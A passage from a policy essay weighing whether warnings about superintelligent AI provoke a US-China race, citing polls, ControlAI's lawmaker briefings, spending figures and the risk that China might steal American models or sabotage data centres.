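The warning creates about ten racers for each one it dissuades when few officials have heard of the prize, but it reduces the number of racers when most have. That reduction depends on the guess that the warning dissuades a tenth of existing racers. If it dissuaded fewer than about one in thirteen, the number would still rise slightly.

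Washington seems to be moving towards the second belief, that AGI is a decisive strategic prize, though nobody has counted how many officials hold it. AI companies openly say that they are trying to build superintelligence, and President Trump has a Super Intelligence Force. But officials can hear the word without learning the theory behind it, especially now that federal agencies are supposed to use the word for all AI. ControlAI, which has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks. ControlAI uses this claim to raise money, but its staff have also asked more lawmakers about the subject than almost anyone else has.

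Many people already agreed with the cautious part of the message by 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. It is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, but these results suggest that a warning aimed at voters doesn't have to start by convincing them that AI could be dangerous.

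More belief in a decisive prize could do the most damage in China. Its government mostly treats AI as a general-purpose technology, and in the contest model most of the extra spending comes when the second country starts to believe in the prize. Beijing also has good reason to prefer its present view. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI. He noted that Alibaba planned to spend over 53 billion dollars on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about 80 billion in 2025 alone.

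A Chinese leader who came to believe in the prize would therefore be joining a race China was losing. He might still order a crash programme, but stealing American models or sabotaging American data centres could look more promising. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from doing either. In that case E would include the risk of war as well as extra spending.

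The Soviet example suggests that Beijing would pay more attention to what Washington does than to what campaigners write. An American crash programme would be much stronger evidence that AGI is a decisive prize than any essay, so a warning written for Americans could do most of its harm by changing American policy. Chinese officials also need to hear about the danger of losing control, because neither government is likely to hold back unless it thinks the other understands the danger too.
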